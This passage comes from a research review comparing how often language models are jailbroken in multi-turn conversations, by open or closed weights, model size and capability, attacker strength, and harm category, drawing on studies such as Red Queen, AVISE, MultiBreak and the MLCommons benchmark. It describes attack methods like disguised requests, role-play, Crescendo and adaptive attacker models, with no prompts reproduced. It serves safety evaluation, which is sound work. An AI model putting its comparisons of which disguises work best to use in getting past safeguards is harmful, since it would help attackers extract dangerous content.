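Franco switched to a newer Qwen model as the attacker between the two rounds of testing, so part of Fable 5.1's higher rate may reflect a better attacker. The study also measures something slightly different from conversation, because the attacker learns from each reply while searching for one message that works, and doesn't necessarily draw the target into a longer exchange.

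*Adaptive Adversaries* isolates that effect by testing AI agents in 21 scenarios where the attacker remembers every reply but the target sees each message afresh. The first message alone succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, and 15 rounds of adaptation raised the rate to between 8.3% and 19.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 8.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 11.1%, a difference the paper treats as a tie. Cisco also ranked the two models in that order, with rates about twice as high. An attacker's ability to learn from refusals evidently accounts for a real part of the risk, even when the target has no long conversation to confuse it.

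OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier ones against adaptive multi-turn attackers, tested without the classifiers that protect the finished product. The scoring is strict: given a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. OpenAI also kept these attackers out of training, so the improvement is less likely to come from memorised attacks. In a separate announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons like these can favour the newer model. For example, the system card explains that OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak set from attacks aimed at earlier GPT models, so the older models were bound to score lower on it.

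The closest comparative evidence here on Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 concerns their predecessors, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1. It is a weak basis for predicting how Gemini 4 or Fable 5.2 will do, given how much Fable 5.1 differed from Fable 5.

### Cisco's two studies side by side

The median multi-turn jailbreak rate is about 67% for the eight open-weight models Cisco tested and about 16% for the 15 closed ones. The open-weight model has the higher rate in 105 of the 120 possible pairs of one open-weight and one closed model. The closed models' advantage is large in these data, but the groups overlap. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning failed more often than every open-weight model except Mistral Large-2, and Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than four of the eight.

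Only two developers, OpenAI and Google, appear in both studies. OpenAI's four closed models had lower multi-turn rates than its open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, at 12% to 25% against 39.66%. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate than its open-weight Gemma-3-1B, at 73.35% against 25.86%. Gemma's very small size may explain its low rate, so the Google comparison is less informative.

The two groups differ much less on single-turn attacks. The eight open-weight models had single-turn success rates between 6.35% and 21.97%. At least five closed models had higher rates, namely the three Nova models and both versions of Grok. Anthropic's closed models and OpenAI's larger GPT models had lower rates than any open-weight model. The increase from single-turn to multi-turn attacks was also larger for open-weight models. In log-odds, it was above 2.8 for five of the eight, and no closed model with both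 rates published exceeded 2.7.

It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models being closed, because the closed group is also newer. All its models except Nova Micro and Nova Lite date from September 2025 or later, while three of the open-weight models date from 2024. Cisco also ran the tests six months apart with different prompts.

The unit of counting could matter even more. Conley and Chang counted attacks, but it is unclear whether Chang and colleagues counted attacks or conversations. With about five attacks in each conversation, the closed models' median of 16% by attack could correspond to anything from 16% to 78% by conversation. If the open-weight rates are by conversation, the comparison overstates the closed models' advantage, which might be small.

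### Open and closed models in the same test

Studies that test both kinds of model with the same procedure avoid these problems. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models attack nine target models in ten-turn conversations. The attackers received one set of instructions and planned the rest themselves. The 70 harmful requests covered seven categories, including cybercrime, weapons and self-harm. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, and only a 5, meaning detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as success.

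| Target model | Weights | Requests that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 90.0% | 80.8–95.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | Open | 71.4% | 59.9–80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 71.4% | 59.9–80.7% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 61.4% | 49.7–72.0% |
| o4-mini | Closed | 34.3% | 24.3–46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 32.9% | 23.0–44.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Closed | 2.9% | 0.8–9.8% |

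The other two targets, the closed Grok 3 and the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick, fell between o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The most vulnerable model is open-weight and the most resistant is closed, but open and closed models are mixed in between. The open-weight Llama 3.1 70B did as well as the closed o4-mini and clearly better than GPT-4o. Claude 4 Sonnet was much more resistant than every other model, which suggests that who develops a model matters more than whether its weights are public.

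When the researchers sent the 70 requests directly, without a surrounding conversation, no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than 4.3% of them. Nearly all the vulnerability in the table therefore appears only under a persistent attacker. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 70 requests, two for Claude 4 Sonnet and 63 for DeepSeek V3. A request probably counts as a success if any of the four attackers obtained the answer, which would make the percentages higher than the rate for a single conversation. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B, which often revealed its strategy, did so on 12.9%.

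Hagendorff and colleagues warn against comparing their rates with those of other studies, because definitions of a successful jailbreak differ so much. Comparisons within their table avoid this problem. The main weakness of these comparisons is that all nine target models now have successors.

Stronger attacks shrink the difference between open and closed models. *ICON* reports success rates of 97.0% against Claude 4.5, 96.5% against GPT-5.1, 92.5% against Gemini 3 Pro and 96.5% against the open-weight Llama 4. The older attack the paper used for comparison succeeded on 75.6% to 89.0% of requests to closed models (about 80% on average) and 82.0% to 86.5% of requests to open-weight ones (about 85%). Cisco's attacker, by contrast, succeeded against the three Claude 4.5 models 11% to 14% of the time. Both results could be right if Claude models resist moderately skilled attackers well and the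 best published methods poorly.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. In *MultiBreak*, ten attempts per request weakened the defenses of the five targets, which include both closed and open-weight models. A closed model from a careful developer seems to require more skill or patience from an attacker, sometimes much more, but not to prevent harmful output entirely.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) summarised tests by CAISI, part of the US standards agency, that compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model, the open-weight R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The four American models in the evaluation included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so the results compare developers more than they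 compare open and closed models. These figures also cover only one common technique, so they are weak evidence about attacks that adapt over a conversation.

Broader comparisons tend to test models with only one message. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested 23 open-weight and four closed models with single questions and did not follow up after refusals, so it describes its figures as lower bounds. A multi-turn comparison on that scale would provide stronger evidence than Cisco's two studies.

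### Protection outside the model

Tests of bare models leave out the filters and monitoring that developers can add to a closed model, so they probably understate the safety advantage of closed products.

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 tested the closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the safeguards the public gets, including classifiers where the developer had set them up. It tested the open-weight models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, with no added safeguards, as they would run on a user's own machine. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. When CAISI used automated attacks to hijack AI agents, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed ones. These tests compare the models as the public can get them, but they don't show whether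 the closed models would still do better with their filters off.

Even a simple safeguard outside the model can help. Hagendorff and colleagues attached a fixed safety instruction to every message that reached the target and repeated ten of their requests with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker. The average peak harm score fell to 2.55 out of 5, from 4.02 in the main experiment. The company that runs a closed model can impose such an instruction on every user, but someone running an open-weight model can delete it.

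A developer that serves its own model can add safeguards around it, but how much they help depends on the developer. FAR.AI found jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaply, even though both are closed products with safeguards in place. It also tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro through its developer's own service, where outer safeguards are possible. In *Security Stress Test*, three attack strategies succeeded against that model between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain tested, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its usefulness.

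Amy Chang of Cisco says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that guardrails reduce risk without eliminating it, and that the bare model "sets the floor" for any product built on it. Outsiders normally use a closed model with added safeguards in place, but anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it in ways that make it less safe.

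## Are larger and more capable models harder to jailbreak in conversation?

A model's size is the number of its parameters, and its capability is how well it does on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The two usually rise together within one developer's range, but the effect on safety isn't obvious. A more capable model should be better at working out what a user really wants, but also at following a long, misleading conversation and writing something useful to an attacker at the end.

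The published measurements disagree. When researchers run the same scripted conversations on many models, the larger ones are mostly jailbroken more often. But attacks that another language model writes and adapts succeed less often as the target becomes more capable than the attacker. Cisco's results for closed models are closer to the scripted results, with GPT-5.4 failing about twice as often over several turns as the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano.

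### Larger models fell for the same script more often

In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) tested whether models notice a user's hidden harmful purpose. The user poses as someone trying to stop another person's crime and requests harmful material only at the end of the conversation. They combined 40 scenarios of varying length with 1,400 harmful actions to make 56,000 test cases. For comparison, they also sent each model the plain request and a single message containing everything the user says in the conversation.

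The ten target models were eight open-weight models with 7 billion to 405 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. Llama3-70B judged the replies using instructions written for this test, and it agreed with human annotators on 96 of 100 sample replies.

| Model | Plain request | One message | Three turns | Five turns | Three turns minus one message |
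|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.79% | 36.84% | 13.36% | 23.21% | −23.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.93% | 20.36% | 52.41% | 77.11% | +32.1 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 2.29% | 26.71% | 37.57% | 38.41% | +10.9 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 2.36% | 23.77% | 52.79% | 46.66% | +29.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 10.93% | 21.28% | 27.19% | 34.54% | +5.9 |
| Qwen2-72B | 1.25% | 29.64% | 38.26% | 54.10% | +8.6 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 0.57% | 10.51% | 29.64% | 34.19% | +19.1 |
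| Mixtral-8×22B | 22.95% | 36.63% | 28.04% | 46.17% | −8.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57% | 49.09% | 30.64% | 54.77% | −18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64% | 64.73% | 87.62% | 85.19% | +22.9 |

Spreading the story over three turns made the smallest Llama and GPT models safer but the larger ones much less safe. Llama3-8B's failure rate fell from 36.84% to 13.36%, while Llama3-70B's rose from 20.36% to 52.41%. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 49.09% to 30.64%, while GPT-4o's rose from 64.73% to 87.62%. Llama3-70B was therefore safer than Llama3-8B in the one-message test but less safe in the three-turn test.

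The table contains five pairs of a smaller and a larger model. At three turns, the larger model failed more often in every pair except Mixtral, where the 8×22B model failed slightly less often than the 8×7B (28.04% against 29.64%). Mixtral-8×22B was also the only model that complied with more than a fifth of the plain requests, so disguising them had less room to raise its failure rate. At four and five turns, it failed more often than the 8×7B. Averaged over all three conversation lengths, the larger model failed more often in every pair, by between 9 and 49 percentage points.

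Part of the smaller models' advantage at three turns also disappeared as conversations got longer. By the fifth turn, Llama3-8B was the only one of the ten models that still failed less often in conversation than on the one-message version.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to competence: larger models follow and accept the invented scenario and know enough to write a detailed plan, while smaller ones lose track of it. When the researchers read the replies by hand, they found that Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B sometimes misunderstood the scenario and produced meaningless plans. They also argue that safety training covers fewer situations than a model's abilities do, and that the gap grows with size. GPT-4o fits this argument well, since it refused more than 99% of the plain requests. The competence explanation is plausible but unmeasured, because the researchers don't report how many of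 the small models' "safe" replies were refusals and how many came from confusion.

A control experiment shows that extra turns do little by themselves and help the attack mainly when they are used to disguise the request. The researchers repeated an undisguised request over three turns, with a bland reply from the assistant in between. GPT-4o failed 0.9% of the time and Llama3-70B 1.1%, almost the same as when the request was made once. The largest increase was 5.8 percentage points, for Llama3.1-405B.

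The link between size and vulnerability also weakens when the attack is strong enough. In a separate test of 50 requests with one of the most effective five-turn scenarios, both GPT models failed on every request, and Llama3.1-405B failed less often than Llama3.1-70B (84% against 98%). Failure rates this high left little room for differences between models to appear. Retraining on such conversations nearly eliminated the weakness, even in Llama3.1-405B, so it is not a fixed property of large models.

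### On newer models the size pattern disappears

In the Red Queen test, the researchers gave each model the whole conversation at once, with the assistant's earlier replies already written, and judged only the final reply. This is unrealistic because in a real conversation the model writes its own replies, and the next scripted message may not fit them.

Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), in *AVISE*, reran the attack on nine newer open-weight models and let each target answer every message itself. They ran 25 of the original conversations both with a fixed script and with a 3-billion-parameter model that could reword each message after the first to suit the target's last reply. An automated judge scored the results, and the researchers then checked every case by hand. The table counts successes by the researchers' verdicts.

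| Target model | Parameters | Fixed script | Adapted script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 7 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Mistral 3.2 | 24 billion | 1 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 2 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 0 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
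| Qwen 3 | 32 billion | 8 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35 billion | 1 of 25 | 3 of 25 |

The fixed script succeeded in 19 of 225 conversations (8%), and the adapted one in 108 (48%). Lempinen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to conversations drifting from the script. Once a target model had answered in its own way, the remaining scripted messages often made little sense, and the final reply was harmless because it was irrelevant. The high success rates in the original Red Queen study are therefore partly due to its ready-made replies, which kept every conversation on script.

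With the fixed script, the automated judge counted 60 successful jailbreaks, but the researchers agreed with only 16 after checking them by hand. The judge put Nemotron 3 Nano's failure rate at 52%, compared with 8% after hand-checking.

Larger models did not fail more often in this test. The three Llama models, from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, had nearly identical results with the adapted script. With 25 cases per model, the test could easily miss a true difference of 20 points between them, but probably not one as large as the 39 points between Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B in the original three-turn test. Across all nine models, larger ones tended to fail less often, with a rank correlation of about −0.68 between size and failures.

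That correlation is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the larger models also tended to be newer. Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 are nearly the same size, yet the older one failed 16 times and the newer one three times. The Nemotron models, which can reason before they answer, may have low figures because some of their answers were cut off. The researchers capped Nemotron output at 768 tokens (word fragments), but raised that limit for the Qwen models because Qwen 3.5 could not finish reasoning within it.

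### Adaptive attacks succeed when the attacker is the stronger model

The quality of a scripted attack doesn't depend on which model receives it. Panfilov and colleagues instead varied the attacker as well as the target, pairing attacker models of different strengths with 29 targets in more than 600 combinations. They tested the first 50 requests from HarmBench with four attack methods. Only one of these, Crescendo, is a multi-turn attack; the other three search for a single message that works. For each pair, they used the success rate of the most effective method, counting a request as a success if any of up to 25 replies was harmful.

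They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. Scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, which may mean that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge, though the researchers don't treat the correlation as proof. Success against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, about 62%, and quickly once the target passed it.

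To turn this into a curve, they defined the capability gap as the difference between the two scores in log-odds:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

A positive gap means that the attacker is the more capable model. They then fitted a straight line for each target, predicting the log-odds of a successful attack from the gap:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

Here k is the change in the log-odds of success per unit of gap, and b is the log-odds when the two models are equally capable. The paper forecasts with a line it describes as the median across targets, with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, so each additional unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6.

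At a gap of +1, the log-odds are 1.73 − 0.79 = 0.94, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.94), or about 72%. The same steps give the other rows of this table, where an attacker that scores 62% faces three different targets.

| Gap | Target's score | Log-odds of success | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 38% | 0.94 | 72% |
| 0 | 62% | −0.79 | 31% |
| −1 | 82% | −2.52 | 7% |

These levels are probably too low. Panfilov and colleagues also list the fitted values for 27 individual targets, and most of the values of b are positive. Without Llama 2 and Llama3-8B, which they also left out of the forecast because the line fitted those models poorly, the medians are about k = 1.45 and b = 1.23. These medians give predicted rates of 94%, 77% and 45% at gaps of +1, 0 and −1. The listed values also agree better with the researchers' description of an attacker as highly effective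 while it "exceeds or matches" the target. Both versions predict that attacks succeed less often as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker, but they differ a great deal on how much a given lead in capability protects the target.

The researchers use the lower line to forecast how often human attackers will succeed. They assume a human would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, so a target that scores 96% is one unit ahead, and the predicted success rate is 7%. The forecast also assumes that a multiple-choice exam captures what makes a person good at jailbreaking, and that attack methods will not change. The success of the human testers in the MHJ study is a reason to doubt that the exam captures this ability, because MMLU-Pro does not test persistence or conversational skill.

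### Conversation plays a small part in the capability curve

The curve mainly describes single-message attacks. Panfilov and colleagues gave Crescendo three eight-round conversations per request and counted a success if any of the 24 replies was harmful. Within these limits, Crescendo did worse overall than the two best single-message methods, though it did relatively well against some of the better-protected targets. They suggest that Crescendo's reputation came from its original tests, which used the more capable GPT-4 as the attacker.

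To save money, the study also ran Crescendo on only some of the attacker-target pairs, leaving out the weakest attackers and every closed target. The closed targets included the reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, which outscored all the attackers and provide the clearest evidence that a capable target resists a weaker opponent. That evidence therefore includes no multi-turn attacks, though the pattern may well hold in conversation too.

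Attack success also declines with capability much more clearly between families than within them. As a rough check, the fitted lines for individual targets imply that an attacker with a score of 62% would succeed about 69% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B and 85% against Llama 3.1 70B. The figures for Llama 3 are about 34% and 58%, though its 8B version is one of a few unusually robust early Llama models. Success rates against the seven sizes of Qwen2.5 are all between about 90% and 99%, with no steady trend. The larger of the two Vicuna models, which are older, resists slightly better.

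Most of the steep fall must then come from the closed models, which differ from the open-weight ones in more than exam scores. Their developers may have given them more safety training, and several of them reason before answering. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise caution in comparing families. They would have preferred to measure safety training directly, for instance by the computing power used for it, but developers rarely publish that figure.

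### Size helps against single messages if safety training comes with it

Experiments on single messages separate the effect of size from that of safety training more clearly. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested mostly classifiers, which sort texts into two groups such as spam and legitimate email. The attacks added a short string of text, usually gibberish, to make the model change a correct answer. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. On spam, a fifty-fold increase in size made the attack more successful.

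The result was different for chat models that had already had safety training. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, each larger model was harder to push into answering harmful requests that it had at first refused. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example. When they trained their classifiers on successful attacks, the larger ones needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. Larger models also resisted attacks better when the attacker put the string in a slightly different place than in training, but no model resisted reliably when the string was at the very beginning of the prompt.

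Safety training could therefore make larger models harder to jailbreak, if the training resembles the attack. But adding a string of gibberish to a prompt is very different from holding a persuasive conversation, and a study of small models suggests that resistance to the two can change in opposite directions.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with 5 billion parameters or fewer, using 70 harmful requests and 12 kinds of attack, including plain requests and Crescendo. Model size was barely correlated with the average attack success rate (+0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1). More capable models, as measured by MMLU, the older exam on which MMLU-Pro builds, tended to fail less often on plain requests (−0.71) but more often under Crescendo (+0.54).

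The researchers also tested a larger model from the Qwen3 family for comparison, which makes the two trends visible in one family.

| Model | Plain request | Crescendo | Multi-turn gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.7% | 30.0% | −5.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.3% | 38.6% | +14.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.9% | 38.6% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.0% | 45.7% | +25.7 |

As the models grow, they refuse more plain requests but give way more often in conversation, so the gap between the two failure rates widens. Each rate is based on 70 requests and has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the order of neighbouring rows could easily change. In the StableLM family, however, the 12-billion-parameter model fails slightly less often under Crescendo than a 1.6-billion one (40.0% against 45.7%). The correlation across all 59 models is stronger evidence than these comparisons within families.

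Wang and colleagues also tested whether weak models fail to follow the attack, which Jiang and colleagues had observed but not tested. They had another model score how relevant each reply was to the harmful request. The families that seemed best at resisting complicated attacks gave the least relevant replies. The clearest case is MobiLlama, whose two versions complied with 53% and 64% of plain requests but only 1% and 9% under Crescendo. These models have little safety training to overcome, but they can't follow the conversation.

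A comparison between two versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini supports the same view. Crescendo succeeded 37.1% of the time against the version that can take in about 4,000 tokens of conversation at a time, and 48.6% against the version that can take in about 128,000. The second version probably did worse because it could retain more of the conversation. Gemma-3-1B's low multi-turn rate in Cisco's study looks less like the result of the model simply being confused, because in Wang and colleagues' test it failed under Crescendo 44.3% of the time, about as often as many models several times its size. Cisco's attacker or scoring method may explain more of the low rate than the model's size does.

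### What each study held fixed

The findings conflict largely because the studies hold different things constant across targets. The Red Queen study used the same script on every target, so larger and smaller models could differ only in their ability to follow the story and their ability to see through it. In 2024, larger models improved more at following the story than at seeing through it, probably because no developer had trained a model on that kind of deception.

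In Panfilov and colleagues' study, the quality of the attack depended on the attacker. Their curve implies that a more capable target is safer against a given attacker, but that this advantage disappears if attackers improve at the same rate. Claims that larger models are safer or less safe are therefore incomplete unless they specify the attack. An old script can work better on a new, larger model than on the smaller model it previously jailbroke, while an old attacker model may have little chance of jailbreaking that same larger model.

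Wang and colleagues also used an adaptive attack, but in their test the more capable targets were more vulnerable. This is probably because they tested models at the bottom of the capability range, where most are too weak to be fully useful to an attacker. Together, the results suggest that success in conversation first rises with the target's capability, as the model becomes able to follow the attack and write a harmful answer, and later falls, as it becomes able to recognise what the attacker is doing. The capability level at which success starts to fall would depend on the attacker and on the target's safety training.

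None of these studies shows the whole rise and fall. The small-model study tested no model above 14 billion parameters, even for comparison, and Panfilov and colleagues ran no conversations against closed models. The AVISE results for Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3 Super could show the start of the fall, but they come from only 25 conversations per model, and training may explain them just as well as capability.

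Capability relative to the attacker also poorly predicts how models rank in Cisco's open-weight study. Llama 3.3-70B is far more capable than the attacker, GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet it failed more than twice as often as GPT-OSS-20b, which has less than a third as many parameters. Differences in how developers train their models can outweigh both model size and the attacker's lower capability.

A low multi-turn jailbreak rate is not enough reason to choose a smaller model over its larger version. If the smaller model also complies readily with direct harmful requests, or if its replies to an attack wander off the subject, the low rate probably comes from confusion, and a better-trained successor of the same size could become easier to jailbreak as it gets better at conversation. The low rate is much better evidence of safety if the model refuses clearly and stays on the subject.

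## Which kinds of harmful request become easier to obtain over a conversation?

In single messages, models rarely help with violent crime or weapons, but they write hate speech more often. Attacks narrow these differences, so success rates tend to rise most for the requests that models refuse most reliably, mostly because those requests start with the lowest rates and have the most room to rise. This doesn't explain why cybercrime requests succeed so often in conversation, or why experts need hours to get help with biological misuse from some models but only minutes for other harms.

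Few studies report results by kind of harm, and those few use different measures: successful conversations, successful attacks, harmful replies or hours of expert work. Their category labels also rarely match.

### Advice and cybercrime succeed most often in scripted conversations

*MultiBreak* is the largest of these tests, with 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns that cover 2,665 distinct requests in 26 categories. It collected harmful requests from 14 older datasets, removed near-duplicates and retrained three open-weight models to turn each request into a conversation. It then tried the conversations on four open-weight models and kept those for which at least three quarters of the automated judges' verdicts were "harmful". Another model rewrote the borderline cases, and the three retrained models were trained further on the conversations that had worked. The five target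 models are all fairly small: a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

With one attempt per conversation and results pooled over the five targets, jailbreaks succeeded in at least 79% of conversations in each of the top five categories: high-risk medical advice, high-risk financial advice, intrusion into computer systems, phishing, and child abuse. Success was lowest, at about 60%, for manipulation by the AI itself, which means replies that nudge users towards unsafe actions or encourage them to depend on a chatbot. Weapons, hate speech and self-harm ranked below the top five.

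These rates are high and fairly close together partly because the researchers kept only conversations that had already worked on other models. If models resist a category well, that mainly reduces the number of conversations in it rather than their success rate. When the same attackers wrote conversations of two to six turns for 50 new requests, 15% to 21% succeeded against the three open-weight targets. Against the same three, 27% to 83% of the benchmark's own conversations succeeded, depending on the target and the judge.

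The number of conversations that survived is therefore a useful second measure. The table compares each group's share of the original requests with its share of the final conversations.

| Group of categories | Share of original requests | Share of final conversations | Final share ÷ original share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk advice (medical, legal, financial, technical) | 8.2% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
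| Cyber intrusion and malware | 10.0% | 16.2% | 1.6 |
| Harmful speech and misinformation | 17.5% | 15.9% | 0.9 |
| Privacy, property and public order | 14.5% | 13.2% | 0.9 |
| Weapons and hazardous substances | 8.8% | 7.5% | 0.9 |
| Self-harm and manipulative AI | 3.7% | 2.7% | 0.7 |
| Violence and exploitation | 12.5% | 8.7% | 0.7 |
| Sexual and adult content | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.5 |
| Fraud and market deception | 20.2% | 8.7% | 0.4 |

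Advice's share of the conversations tripled and cyber intrusion's grew by more than half, while the shares of fraud and sexual content fell by half or more. *MultiBreak* attributes these shifts to how hard each category is to jailbreak. The shifts are only a rough guide to that difficulty, because the final set also includes conversations from older datasets with their own mix of topics.

The result for advice is weak evidence about jailbreaks. Developers want their models to answer most medical, legal and financial questions, so an attacker may have no refusal to overcome, and whether a particular answer is harmful is often debatable. Automated judges disagree far more about some categories than others, and legal advice is among the categories they disagree about most. The result for cyber intrusion is better evidence of a real weakness, since that category ranks near the top on both measures.

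### Cisco's category rates rest on a handful of attacks per model

Conley and Chang sort their multi-turn results for 15 closed models into much narrower categories. Among categories with at least 50 attacks in total, the success rate ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats (2 of 54 attacks) to 61.33% for murder (46 of 75). Other high rates were 56.00% for human exploitation, 50.67% for forest exploitation, 48.00% for branded content and 41.33% for prompt extraction, which normally means getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions. Across all categories, the 15 models averaged about 27.5%.

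The difference between murder and bomb threats is too large to be due to chance. If all categories were equally hard and every attack were an independent trial, the highest of about 90 samples of 75 attacks would be near 40%, well short of the observed 61%. The order near the top is much less certain because each of those rates has a margin of error of about 11 points. Murder, human exploitation and forest exploitation could easily change places in a new test.

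The figures support no claims about individual models. Seventy-five attacks over 15 models is five attacks per model, so a model's rate in a category can only be a multiple of 20%. In five independent attacks, a model with a true failure rate of 30% would show 0% about one time in six, and 60% or more about one time in six. Two models with that true rate would differ by 40 points or more about 30% of the time. Conversations in the study contained 4.8 attacks on average, so the five might come from one conversation, which would make them even less informative.

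Measuring each model in each category with a margin of error of 10 percentage points would take about 80 attacks per combination. For 15 models and roughly 90 categories, that is more than 100,000 attacks, compared with the 6,986 in the study. Conley and Chang recommend using the category figures only to decide what to test next.

The choice of prompts also affects the order of the categories. Some of the violence and self-harm prompts were deliberately difficult, so a high rate for murder does not mean that models are generally most willing to help with murder. The single-turn and multi-turn rates also cannot be compared by category, because the single-turn test used a different set of labels. On that test, the weakest content types were hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) and specialised advice (23.18%).

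### Disguising a request in one message has a similar effect on every hazard

The clearest comparison of plain and disguised requests by harm category comes from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which presents the first complete run of a test from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. Every attack in the test is a single message, so the results can't show what extra turns do. They do show how the effect of disguising a request varies by harm category, and most multi-turn attacks also work by disguising the request. In the Red Queen study, for example, repeating an undisguised request over three turns hardly raised the success rate.

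Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-OSS 120B, on 24 requests in each of 11 hazard categories. They sent each request plainly, then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques, and a group of automated judges scored the replies. The results cover 11 techniques and exclude a twelfth that the judges couldn't score properly. The gap in the table is the rate under attack minus the rate for plain requests. The last column shows what each hazard's gap would be if its rate under attack were the overall average of 18.65%.

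| Hazard | Unsafe replies, plain | Unsafe replies, under attack | Gap in points | Gap if every hazard reached 18.65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.1 | 17.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.6 | 13.4 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.6 | 9.8 |
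| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.6 | −1.7 |

Plain requests produced unsafe replies between 1.56% and 20.31% of the time, depending on the hazard. Under attack, the rates were closer together, from 14.78% to 22.66%. The rates for violent crimes and weapons, which were lowest for plain requests, rose the most. Sexual content had the highest rate for plain requests and was the only hazard whose rate fell under attack.

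How a request was disguised mattered more than the type of harm it involved. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time, and attacks that asked for the answer in a fixed structure did so 32.8% of the time. The rate was 12.0% to 14.9% for attacks that changed only the surface of the text, such as by encoding it. Maple and colleagues suggest that making a request seem legitimate works better than unusual spelling or encoding. A conversation gives an attacker more room to do this, but the benchmark did not test that.

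### A low starting rate makes a wide gap

If attacks brought every harm to the same rate, the gap between the rate under attack and the rate for plain requests would narrow by one point for every extra point in the plain rate. With that common rate set at 18.65%, subtracting the plain rate from it predicts each of the 11 gaps to within about four points. The gap actually narrows by slightly less, about 0.8 points for each extra point in the plain rate, and the plain rate alone accounts for about 84% of the variation in the gaps.

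Maple and colleagues explain the convergence by how refusal works. A low plain rate means that models recognise the request and decline it. If the disguise stops them from recognising it, all of that protection is lost, so the hazards with the most protection lose the most. The researchers also point out that hazards with a high plain rate have less room to rise, but that can't matter much here, because even sexual content had almost 80 points of room. The pattern also holds in log-odds, as attacks multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 13 for violent crimes and by only 1.3 for hate.

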